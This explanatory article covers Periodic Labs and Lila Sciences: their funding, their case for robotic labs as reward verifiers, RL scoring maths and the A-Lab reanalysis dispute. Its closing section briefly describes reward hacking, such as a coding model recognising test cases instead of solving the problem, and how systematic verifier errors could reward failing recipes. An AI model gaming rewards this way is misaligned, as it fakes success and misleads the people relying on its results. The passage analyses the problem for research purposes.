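# Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences and the bet that automated laboratories can supply reward signals for scientific AI

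## Who are Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, and what are they being paid to build?

Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are American companies that build AI models for science and robotic laboratories for those models to run. Both are betting that AI developers have nearly used up the text on the internet, and that models can train on the results of real experiments instead.

The method behind the bet is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at writing programs that sort lists of names. The model writes a hundred versions. A test program runs each version on lists whose correct order the developer already knows, and returns a 1 if the output matches and a 0 if it doesn't. If twelve versions pass, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers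 so that programs like those twelve become more likely and programs like the other eighty-eight become less likely. The cycle then repeats with a new task. Each complete attempt, from the question to the scored result, is called a rollout. The score is the reward signal, and the test program is the verifier.

A reward of this kind is verifiable because it comes from checking whether an answer is correct. Much of ChatGPT's manner comes instead from rewards based on human preference. Maini (2026) explains in *Periodic Labs*, a profile of the company, that human judges repeatedly compared pairs of answers and OpenAI trained the chatbot on their preferences. Maini credits verifiable rewards, combined with a great deal of computing power, for the reasoning models that followed. But verifiable rewards require a way to check the answer. No test program can determine whether a compound that nobody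 has made will conduct electricity without loss, so somebody has to make the compound and measure it.

The companies want a self-driving laboratory to do that job, with software choosing the experiments, machines carrying out much of the work, and the results guiding the next choice. The idea is older than either company. Self-driving laboratories already run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026), though its title suggests they still need human help. Besides searching for things like better batteries, Periodic and Lila plan to use the experiments to train the model that designs them.

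### Periodic Labs

Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded Periodic in San Francisco in May 2025. At Google Brain, Fedus co-wrote the 2021 paper on the Switch Transformer, a language model with more than a trillion adjustable parameters. Fedus then moved to OpenAI, helped create ChatGPT and became vice president of research. Fedus specialized there in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Cubuk has a doctorate in physics from Harvard and led the materials and chemistry team at Google Brain and DeepMind, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), Periodic's law firm. Cubuk's work there included GNoME, a system that predicted new crystals without making them.

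Their plan draws on both careers. Maini writes that Periodic plans to use roughly the training method Fedus helped develop for ChatGPT, with experiments in place of human preferences. Fedus says an experiment in the loop "becomes our reward function for our agents."

The stated goal is a high-temperature superconductor. Superconductors carry current with no resistance, but every known one that works at ordinary pressure has to be very cold. The highest working temperature the founders cite is about 135 kelvin, or −138 °C. Physicists have been trying to raise that figure for decades, and some claimed advances were retracted.

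Periodic's first laboratory does powder synthesis: robots mix powders of known materials in chosen proportions and heat them until they react to form a new material. This method can produce many solids, including superconductors and magnets. Cubuk has compared the dexterity required to that of the coffee-making robots in airports, so Periodic can work at volume without waiting for better robotics. The company also uses its simulations and measurements for mid-training, in which developers train an existing language model further on a large body of specialist data before RL begins.

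Periodic's customers are buying help with more ordinary problems than finding a superconductor. *Investing in Periodic Labs* (Midha, 2025) mentions work for space, defense and semiconductor companies, including help for chip makers with heat dissipation and agents that run simulations automatically. The post announces an investment in the company and has a promotional tone, but Maini also reports that Periodic had chip-industry customers and some revenue by March 2026. The founders describe the product as an "intelligence layer" for industrial researchers who now move manually between the literature, simulations and lab work. They have not published a pricing model, so it is unclear whether customers are paying for software, contract research or a share in the results.

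### Lila Sciences

Lila came out of biotechnology. Flagship Pioneering, a firm that starts companies inside its own laboratories, founded it in 2023, according to The Pharma Letter's *Lila Sciences raises $235 million to expand AI-driven research platform* (2025). Geoffrey von Maltzahn, Lila's chief executive and co-founder, puts the start somewhat earlier. His launch announcement of March 2025, *Join Our Mission*, describes about three years of work within Flagship.

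Lila calls its aim "scientific superintelligence." The phrase refers partly to the AI's ability, since Lila says it wants superhuman performance in the most valuable areas of science. More concretely, it refers to how much of the work the AI would do. As BiopharmaTrend describes the platform, it should not only answer scientific questions but automate the whole scientific method, from generating a hypothesis through designing and running the experiment to learning from the result.

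Lila calls its self-driving laboratories AI Science Factories and wants them to cover the life sciences, chemistry and materials. Lila says the first had run hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments by September 2025, when the company was planning sites in Boston, San Francisco and London. It told Reuters in an interview that leadership in AI for science will depend on who owns the largest automated laboratory, not just the biggest data center (The Star, *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing*, 2025). Lila plans to sell to large research organizations. Von Maltzahn told AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that Lila was arranging to build scientific agents for companies that are strict about how their data is handled.

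Periodic starts with one problem in solid-state physics, while Lila starts with three broad fields. Periodic can therefore use one family of furnaces and measuring instruments, and its thousandth result will be comparable with its first. Lila needs separate equipment for cells, catalysts and alloys, which costs more but makes it less dependent on any one field producing results.

How much the difference matters depends on whether training in one field improves a model's work in another. If learning from superconductors makes a model better at magnets and coolants, Periodic gives up little by starting small. If it doesn't, Periodic will have to build a new pipeline for each kind of customer, and Lila's breadth will amount to several separate projects. Fedus and Cubuk say they don't know how well a system trained on superconductivity data will do on magnetism, let alone on a more distant field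 like fluid mechanics.

Other companies are making similar bets. Radical AI, founded in 2024, has robotic materials laboratories at the Brooklyn Navy Yard and began with alloys for hypersonic flight.

### The money

Periodic announced a $300 million seed round on September 30, 2025, when the company was four months old. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Midha then worked, led the round, according to both Midha's announcement and Wilson Sonsini's. The law firm lists Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and the venture firm Felicis among the other participants. SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025) cites an expected valuation of $1 billion before the new money, which fits the $1.3 billion that Maini gives for the company afterwards.

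Lila raised its $350 million Series A in two parts. The first was $235 million in September 2025, at a valuation of roughly $1.23 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). The second added Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures, as an investor and raised the valuation above $1.3 billion. Lila Sciences' *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025) gives a total of $550 million, including the seed round of March 2025. The backers include Michigan's state retirement system and a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund.

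Both companies then sought much more money. In March 2026 Periodic was reportedly discussing raising $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion. Forbes later reported a valuation of $7.5 billion and named the lead investor as AMP, a new investment vehicle founded by Midha, according to a summary by gentic.news. Midha had already backed Periodic at $1.3 billion and would also be setting the new price, which makes it weaker evidence of what a disinterested buyer would pay. As of June 12, 2026, Maini had seen no confirmation that the round had closed.

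Lila was discussing a larger round. Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes a raise of about $2 billion, with the California Public Employees' Retirement System and NVentures as anchor investors, that would value the company at about $10.5 billion including the new money. Six months later, Lila was still in talks to raise funds at a much higher valuation than its last, according to a Reuters report cited in Faisal's *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs* (2026).

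| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lila | $200 million seed | – | Closed | Lila Sciences |
| September 2025 | Periodic | $300 million seed | $1.3 billion with new money | Closed | Maini |
| September–October 2025 | Lila | $350 million Series A | Over $1.3 billion | Closed | Lila Sciences, Faisal |
| March 2026 | Periodic | $500 million | $7 billion | Talks; no confirmed close by June 2026 | Maini |
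| June 2026 | Lila | About $2 billion | About $8.5 billion before new money | Talks; Lila still seeking funds in December 2026 | Bloomberg, Faisal |

### Amazon as a customer

On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced Discovery Labs, a program in which its own research teams will use Lila's AI and robotic laboratories. Amazon is committing up to $100 million, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026), which repeats the company's terms. The money is a fee rather than an investment, since Amazon will pay it to use Lila's platform, according to 东方财富网's *亚马逊将向AI初创公司Lila Sciences支付高达1亿美元 用于使用其平台* (2026), a one-line wire item. Lila may receive much less than the maximum. Amazon is also Lila's main supplier of cloud computing, so some of the money may well return to Amazon.

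The program starts with nine projects, according to 范 (2026) in *亞馬遜擬投1億美元 AI機器人找材料*. They include liquid coolants for data centers, catalysts that turn plant matter into aviation fuel, coatings for plastic-free packaging, and a search for the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. The AI suggests an experiment, Lila's robots run it, and the result feeds into the next suggestion. Amazon requires more than a good laboratory measurement and will count a material as a discovery only if it works in use, for example if a coolant stays stable at the scale of a full data center. Many promising materials fail at that point because they wear out or cost too much to make.

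Amazon gets the rights to the discoveries. Faisal, again relaying Reuters, writes that Amazon will own them "through a perpetual licence," though ownership and a licence are different legal arrangements. 范 says the intellectual property will belong to Amazon. Either way, Lila earns a fee and Amazon keeps most of the gain from a better coolant.

The data may matter more to Lila than the patents. Lila's central claim is that experimental results improve its models, so the most valuable right it could hold is permission to train on its customers' results. AWS and Lila are building the cloud system to keep different research teams' data separate, and plan to open it to drugmakers, chemical companies and others in the second half of 2027. Customers will like that separation, but it could slow how quickly Lila accumulates the shared data that is supposed to distinguish it from competitors.

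### Are the valuations ahead of the science?

The financial objection is that investors are paying for discoveries that nobody has made yet, in a business with high fixed costs. Furnaces, robots and technicians make waiting for a big result more expensive than it is for a software company. Maini argues that several years without a definitive result would make each new funding round harder to raise, even if the approach were sound. Maini also attributes the proposed fivefold increase in Periodic's valuation to early sales rather than a scientific breakthrough.

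At $7 billion, Periodic would be worth two and a half times as much as two listed companies, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Schrödinger, combined. Recursion, which uses AI to look for drugs, had a market value of $1.7 billion in June 2026 on revenue of $66 million over the previous twelve months. Schrödinger, which sells physics-based simulation software, was worth $1.1 billion on revenue of $256 million in 2025. Periodic would need annual sales of about $1.6 billion to match Schrödinger's ratio of value to revenue, or about $270 million to match Recursion's. The comparison is loose, since neither company runs the kind of laboratory that Periodic does, and investors in a one-year-old company are paying for growth.

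Periodic's founders reply that the superconductor was never meant to be the company's only source of revenue. They describe it as a tree of smaller goals, such as a laboratory that can make a material unaided or a model that can run its own simulations, each of which is worth money to a manufacturer before any superconductor exists. "Technology and capital are intertwined," they say, meaning that customers fund the science. Lila gives a similar answer. Von Maltzahn told Reuters that the company will not itself take molecules into clinical trials or scale up new energy technologies, which leaves the most expensive stages of development to its partners.

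Chip makers are already paying Periodic, and Amazon has agreed to pay Lila, which is a good answer to the worry that the companies will have nothing to sell for a decade. These deals do less to justify the valuations. Helping a chip maker with an overheating product could be a healthy business and still be worth far less than $7 billion if every new customer needs as much laboratory work as the last one did. For that price to make sense, each paid job would have to produce a model that does the next job better, including jobs in other fields. Fedus and Cubuk say they cannot yet count on that kind of transfer.

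## Why do they say that AI needs its own laboratories?

Periodic and Lila could have sold software to scientists who already have laboratories. They built their own because of an argument about how AI models learn, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The best models have used up the text on the internet. Periodic's 2025 launch statement put that text at about 10 trillion tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Lila's *A New Kind of Scientific Reasoning Model* likewise describes the internet data behind current AI as "exhausted."
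2. Much of what a scientist needs was never in that text. The most valuable facts at the frontier are unwritten because nobody has run the experiments, as Maini puts Periodic's view. What researchers do publish is noisy, short on detail and almost entirely about successes.
3. Reinforcement learning has made models strong where a verifier can check their answers, as in mathematics and coding.
4. In empirical science, only an experiment can do the checking. In Periodic's words, "the ground truth is the experiment."
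5. So a company that wants to build an AI scientist has to run laboratories. Lila calls its own "the world's largest verifier for science."

Fedus made the case at length in October 2026 on a podcast called The Frontier. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an account of the interview by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, begins with the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI had released earlier that month. If a model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, the compiler can determine whether the proof is right, but no compiler can determine whether an alloy will crack when it gets hot.

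### Has the text run out?

Ten trillion tokens is a low estimate. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos et al. (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They allowed for the poor quality of much web text and for models' ability to train on good text several times. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if training runs kept growing. By that forecast, Periodic was one to seven years early.

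Progress has continued even if developers have run short of text. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from an unreleased model about a year after Periodic's launch statement. This doesn't prove that plenty of text is left, because a better training method can improve a model without new text.

But the case for laboratories doesn't depend on a halt, so it holds even if Epoch's estimate is right and Periodic's is wrong. A model that could predict every page on the internet perfectly would still have no way to look up the properties of a compound that nobody has made.

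### What the papers leave out

Fedus sees three problems with the published record in materials science. Two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions. A paper may report the synthesis of a material in one sentence, leaving out something like a million choices about how it was done. And nearly all the experiments reported online succeeded, so a model trained on them learns from a badly skewed sample.

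Suppose five papers report making a compound by heating powders to about 900 °C. A model trained on those papers will learn to recommend 900 °C. It can't learn whether 700 °C would have worked as well or 1,100 °C would have destroyed the sample, because the people who tried those temperatures didn't publish. A laboratory that records every run would have those results, including the failures, which would teach the model more than another success at 900 °C.

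Fedus cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what good data can do. It worked because scientists had spent decades building a large, consistent collection of measured protein structures. Materials science has no comparable collection. The example supports the claim that AI needs good experimental data, but it counts against the claim that AI needs its own laboratories, because DeepMind used measurements that other laboratories had already made.

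Some knowledge that seems to be missing may also exist but be hard for models to reach. According to Anthropic's *Agents in biology*, AI agents have advanced faster in coding than in biology partly because software has reliable, structured interfaces, while the systems for retrieving and validating biological data are often brittle and inconsistent. Better databases would help agents reach this data, at a lower cost than laboratory furnaces.

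Fedus says that soon after Periodic set up its first small laboratory, the scientists and engineers reported that they couldn't make sense of all the data it produced and needed help. Difficulty interpreting data is a good reason to want AI in a laboratory, but a weaker reason to want more laboratories.

More data of any kind may not be what discovery requires. In a January 2026 position paper called *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy argued that Einstein reached general relativity by changing the assumptions other physicists reasoned from, not by having more observations. Zahavy thinks current language models can't make that kind of leap, according to DeepTech深科技's *Jeff Dean单飞后首次公开亮相* (2026). If so, a model trained on a million furnace runs might become excellent at materials engineering without discovering any new physics. But the paper also partly supports the companies'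 case, because it traces the weakness to models' lack of contact with the physical world and suggests that models able to intervene in an environment might overcome it.

Fedus uses a thought experiment to argue that intelligence alone isn't enough. Suppose a system has taken in everything humans know, thrown out the claims that contradict each other, and run simulations on what remains. It now has several hypotheses about the world, but it can't tell which one is true without testing them. Periodic made the same point when it wrote "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient" in its launch statement, which Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* reprints in part.

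### What can check an answer?

The claim that models improve fastest where a verifier can check them is the best supported of the five. Fedus, who worked on both kinds of training at OpenAI, says that reward models built from human preferences mostly capture style, intent and form, and are not very sensitive to correctness. Coding agents improved rapidly once they could run their code, see it fail and try again. Brendan Foody, the podcast's host, added that GitHub, the main public archive of software, supplies coding with huge numbers of ready-made tests. Most sciences have no equivalent. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* similarly reports that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as the decades-old problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which AI was solving several a month.

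A slow verifier may not have the same effect. A Marginal Revolution post compares autonomous laboratories with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess in nine hours and then beat the best chess software of the time. The post concedes that experiments are generally more open-ended than chess, though not in every domain. The time and expense of each trial are probably a bigger difference. AlphaZero could play game after game against itself at almost no cost because the rules of chess fit inside a computer, while a furnace experiment has to run for as long as the physical process takes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes a similar contrast between mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

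Making a material sometimes tells you whether your prediction about it was right. But if the synthesis fails, the compound may be impossible to make, or the robot may have used the wrong recipe. "Partly informative" is therefore more accurate than Midha's claim that making the material tells you "definitively."

The companies also accept simulation as a way to check some ideas. Fedus says Periodic started with materials partly because good simulators already exist for many of them. Lila's model uses quantum chemistry solvers and molecular dynamics programs, which calculate how atoms and molecules should behave. Both companies use simulation to narrow down the candidates and experiments to decide among those that remain. Simulation could seriously compete with the laboratory only if its results were good enough to act on without an experiment.

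Simulations are often not enough to judge new materials. They can estimate whether an arrangement of atoms would be stable once it existed, but that doesn't establish which powders to mix, how long to heat them, or whether they would form some other compound first. In Discovered Materials' benchmark, only one of more than 500 computer-generated candidates was judged plausible enough to try making. That may be too harsh, since it reflects a judgement about what is worth trying rather than failed attempts at synthesis. Still, a model rewarded only on the calculation could become very good at proposing materials that chemists wouldn't consider worth trying to make.

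Simulation is especially poorly suited to the search for better superconductors, one of Periodic's goals. The superconductors with the highest working temperatures at ordinary pressure are copper oxides, and physicists have no agreed theory of why they work. A program can't reliably score a candidate on a property that nobody knows how to calculate, so experiments are almost the only way to check one.

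### Does the laboratory have to be their own?

Even if AI scientists need experiments, they might not need to own the equipment, and several companies are trying other arrangements.

In August 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and three longtime colleagues founded Discovery Loop to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it and learning from the result. Periodic, in which Dean is an individual investor, follows the same cycle. But Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning research, where experiments run entirely on computers. An experiment might change a model's training code and measure whether the model improves. In an August talk reported by DeepTech深科技, Dean described cutting a week-long iteration to an hour and running thousands of experiments in parallel.

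By December Discovery Loop had raised a $1.2 billion seed round, four times the size of Periodic's. Dean writes in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company's 43 people had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. That figure does not measure discoveries. Discovery Loop has begun to share early results with a small group of companies.

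Outside machine learning, Discovery Loop's plan is harder to distinguish from Periodic's. The company says its approach will be able to solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering, and mentions better medicines and economical solar power. But someone has to measure whether a medicine works, and patients take longer than an hour to respond. In his launch thread, which an investor reprinted in Jacobs and Dean's *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, Dean spoke more modestly of helping with "important subproblems" in such challenges. DeepTech深科技 also relays a Google DeepMind team's July 2026 argument that AI is making hypotheses easy to produce, but cells still need time to grow and chemicals time to react, so laboratory work sets the pace. Machine learning research doesn't have this constraint, but Discovery Loop hasn't shown that other fields can avoid it.

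Anthropic searched existing data. In September 2026 it announced that agents running its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system with repeated stretches of DNA like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers set about 950 agents to search a massive DNA database, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). The company's scientists gave only high-level direction, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026).

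*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the announcement had become controversial by early October. Bassi considers the discovery a major advance because the AI worked mostly on its own, but notes that Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does, so it may or may not be useful. The unknown function matters most for the argument about laboratories, because the agents could find the pattern by reading existing sequences, but finding out what the enzymes do takes experiments. Anthropic announced a new laboratory of its own to run those experiments at the same time as the discovery.

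Anthropic also uses outside laboratories. Claude designed protein binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and two outside laboratories tested them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. In a related trial, Claude analysed a contract laboratory's raw measurements of chemical samples in 23 and 19 minutes. It calculated one sample's purity as 96.4%, while the laboratory had found 96.33%. The Next Web reports that the laboratory had taken four days to get from its first measurement to a finished report. A developer can evidently buy measurements from a contractor and avoid much of the wait by having a model interpret them, though the model can't shorten the time it takes to make the sample.

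Lila's own business depends on customers who want AI to do science but don't own the laboratories to do it in. Amazon, for example, is paying to use Lila's laboratories so that it doesn't have to build its own.

Periodic's best argument for having its own laboratories is that it needs detailed records. For every experiment, Fedus wants to know the hypothesis, how the scientists carried out the work, and what happened. A set of physics simulations from twenty years ago would be almost useless to Periodic on its own, because nobody could tell what its makers were trying to do or whether they succeeded. Periodic once asked its scientists to wear GoPro cameras around the laboratory, but they didn't like it, and the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. A contract laboratory would be unlikely to agree to the cameras at all.

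Another reason to own a laboratory is the number of experiments that training requires. A developer who wants to test a finished idea may need only a few, and can buy them from a contractor. Reinforcement learning needs many more. If a training step compares a hundred attempts at writing a program, the equivalent step in materials science could require a hundred syntheses, and then another hundred for the next task. At that volume, buying a furnace may be cheaper than paying a contractor's margin on every sample.

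The companies' argument therefore depends very little on their claim about exhausted text. It also leaves room for simulation as a partial verifier, which they already accept in practice. It does depend on the claim that important facts are missing from the record and that only experiments will supply them. That claim is enough to show that AI scientists need access to a laboratory, but the case for owning one depends on the further hope that physical experiments can supply reward signals for science as automatic tests did for coding. If they can, Periodic and Lila will need more experiments, with fuller records, than anyone is likely to sell them. If experiments turn out to be useful mainly for testing a model's best ideas, most developers would do better to rent laboratory time.

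## How does an experiment become a reward, and how far can it be trusted?

Periodic's founders have outlined their training loop. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues describe a similar one in detail in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023). They built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes and tests powders. Cubuk, then at Google DeepMind, was a co-author.

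### From a recipe to a score

One of the A-Lab's targets was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen that simulations predicted would be stable. A model trained on 33,343 recipes from published papers suggested four sets of starting powders, mostly by analogy with similar compounds. A second model picked the temperature.

Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, let them cool and ground up the product for X-ray diffraction (XRD). The atoms in a crystal repeat at regular distances, so X-rays scatter strongly only at certain angles. The instrument records a peak at each of these angles, and the pattern of peaks differs from one crystal structure to another. A mixture produces several overlapping patterns.

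Software turned the peaks into a score. A neural network predicted which compounds the sample contained. Another program calculated the pattern that mixture should produce, then adjusted the amounts and other details until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. This method is called Rietveld refinement. The recipe passed if the target made up more than half of the sample by weight.

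All four recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ failed, probably because the samples melted at 1,100 °C. Szymanski and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that at 800 °C the same powders formed two other phosphates, which had little tendency to react further. The A-Lab's software recorded those reactions and looked for powders that might avoid them. One new combination, heated to 1,000 °C, gave a sample that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

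The A-Lab used its results to choose the next recipe. Periodic also wants to use them to change the model that does the choosing.

### From a score to a better model

Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the score that a model can expect on average:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x for a task such as making a particular compound, y for the model's attempt and r for the score. E is the average over tasks and attempts.

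A common method is the group-relative update. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

It then changes the model's numbers in this direction:

Δθ ∝ (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model produces attempt i, and ∇ log π is the change to θ that raises this probability fastest. Attempts therefore become more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it. If 4 of 16 recipes work, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

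If all 16 recipes fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. When only 5% of recipes work, all 16 fail in 44% of groups. A graded score helps because a sample that is 30% target material can then score higher than one that is 10%, even though both fail.

### Mid-training uses the same data differently

A result can also enter a model through mid-training, which can use any past record without a score, whereas RL needs a score for each new attempt. Suppose a run at 900 °C produced the wrong compound. In mid-training, the model learns to predict the written record of that run, including the failure. In RL, the failure makes the model less likely to propose that recipe again.

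Periodic's founders described both uses as plans in a 2025 podcast episode, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. The mid-training data would include crystal structures and accounts of how people made particular materials.

Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, a podcast with two Lila executives, describes RL at Lila as a way to generate data, with nature as the verifier, and puts the result at more than 10 trillion tokens of experimentally verified reasoning. Even if Lila had run a million experiments, that would be over 10 million tokens per experiment, far more than a single attempt normally produces, so Lila is presumably checking many pieces of reasoning against each result. That is a sensible use of expensive data, but it differs from running a new experiment for every rollout.

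### Sixteen million scores

A developer would want to avoid running an experiment for every score because it could take decades. Suppose each training update uses 1,000 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and training runs for 1,000 updates. That requires 16 million scores, which would take about 44 years at 1,000 experiments a day. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At that rate, it would need more than 2,000 years. Other kinds of experiment are faster. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review, describes a system that makes and measures an estimated 216 thin-film devices per workday.

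Buying more furnaces would solve only part of the problem, because each update has to wait for its results. The A-Lab warms its samples slowly, so a synthesis at 900 °C takes about seven hours before cooling begins. Running a thousand such rounds one after another would take almost ten months, even with unlimited furnaces.

The companies' main answer is to score most attempts with a faster method. Periodic plans to use simulators and correct them when experimental results differ from their predictions. If only one attempt in a hundred were tested in the furnace, the 44 years would shrink to 160 days. That saving depends on how well the simulator scores the other ninety-nine. At the A-Lab, targets that simulations rated as more stable were not clearly easier to make, although nearly all the targets had rated well to begin with. The gap between simulation and reality is also one of the bottlenecks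 that Lila's executives most want to remove.

Old results can replace some new experiments too. By the end of its run, the A-Lab had recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances. The software skipped any proposed recipe that would only lead to a mixture the lab had already tested, which cut the number of possible experiments for some targets by up to 80%.

Measurements can also get faster. Lila says it rebuilt a gas sorption test, which measures how much gas a porous material takes up, to run about 2,500 times faster. Faster measurement helps most when measuring was the slow step. An A-Lab scan takes eight minutes, so even an instant scan would barely shorten an experiment that spends seven hours in the furnace. In biology, Lila's chief technology officer, Andy Beam, points out that you can't speed up the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins.

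Together these replies make the scheme plausible, but they also change it. Simulators and old records would supply most of the rewards, and new experiments would be used to check their accuracy.

### How many of the passes are real?

Experiments can also give wrong results. Suppose 5% of candidates work, and a test passes 90% of those but also 5% of the ones that don't. Out of 10,000 candidates, 500 work and 450 of them pass. Of the 9,500 that don't work, 475 also pass. Only about 49% of the candidates that pass actually work.

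Requiring two independent passes raises the share of passing candidates that are real successes to about 94%, with 405 real successes and about 24 false ones. The laboratory only has to retest the 925 candidates that passed the first time, but the retest wrongly rejects another 45 real successes.

A figure of 49% would be disastrous for someone announcing a discovery, but RL can tolerate it better. If a recipe works with probability p, its expected score on this test is 0.05 + 0.85p, which rises with p, so random errors slow learning without pushing it in the wrong direction.

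Systematic errors are worse. A recipe that never works but always passes the test would earn an average score of 1, while a recipe that works half the time and isn't affected by the error would earn 0.475. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the bad recipe would pass again.

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, appeared in *Nature* in November 2023 and reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon wrote on X that the analysis had very serious problems. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, posted additional data in its defence. He agreed that a human could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, according to Chemistry World (2024).

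Palgrave then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others on a full reanalysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 43 products, including two that people had finished by hand. Of these, 36 counted as full successes because the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample. They found errors in 35 of the 36, often more than one:

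| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Disorder caused the most trouble. In the simulations, each kind of atom had its own place in the crystal, but in many real compounds two kinds of atom share the same places at random. XRD sometimes can't distinguish the ordered structure from the disordered one. One of the A-Lab's supposed discoveries contained lead, tin and antimony, and its predicted pattern was almost identical to that of a known compound, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had probably made the known compound.

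The only compound in their table without an error is CaFe₂P₂O₉, and even that exists in nature. Mineralogists described it in 2023, after the A-Lab researchers had submitted their paper.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (January 2026) revised the result in *Author Correction* to 36 compounds from 57 targets, with four inconclusive and 17 not obtained. They dropped one compound because it had mistakenly been in the training data. They also said the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science." Their list differs from the list of 36 in the reanalysis because it includes compounds that made up less than half of a sample.

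The A-Lab team still maintains that the lab made the 36 compounds. They checked the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. But they count a disordered version of a target as a success, while their critics see it as a known material under a new name. Both sides could accept the same measurement and still disagree about whether the experiment succeeded. Success therefore has to be defined before training, because training will reward whatever passes the test. The A-Lab's test was bad at identifying new materials but much better at recognising the right composition and basic structure, though the team's own check left four of 40 reported successes unresolved.

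A later A-Lab project, *The Precursor Genome*, brought back human review. Software interpreted the XRD scans for this dataset of 1,035 reactions, and human experts validated 1,950 of the software's refinements. That makes the data more trustworthy, but checking millions of rewards this way would be impractical.

### GNoME and the problem of too many candidates

GNoME, the DeepMind system that Cubuk worked on, drew similar criticism. In 2023 it predicted 2.2 million new crystals and identified 380,000 as stable candidates, according to Maini. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of the predictions and noticed the same problem with disorder. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri wrote in 2024 that they had found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They also objected to calling the predicted compounds "materials" before anyone had shown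 a use for them.

GNoME's predictions can still be useful as a list of things to try. According to the review *From prediction to realization*, AI systems have identified millions of stable structures, but laboratories had made only several hundred by the time it was published. Periodic will need a way to avoid spending furnace time on ordered versions of compounds that chemists already know.

### Can a model cheat a furnace?

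Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Cubuk told The Cognitive Revolution that physical measurements are "hard to hack."

That is convincing for a property like strength, since clever wording can't stop a weak metal bar from breaking. It is also fairly convincing for superconductivity. Cubuk says that a material's superconducting temperature usually depends more on its basic crystal structure than on small defects, so an imperfect sample can still give a useful result. And if a powder really carried current without resistance at 200 kelvin, it would matter little if the software had got its formula wrong.

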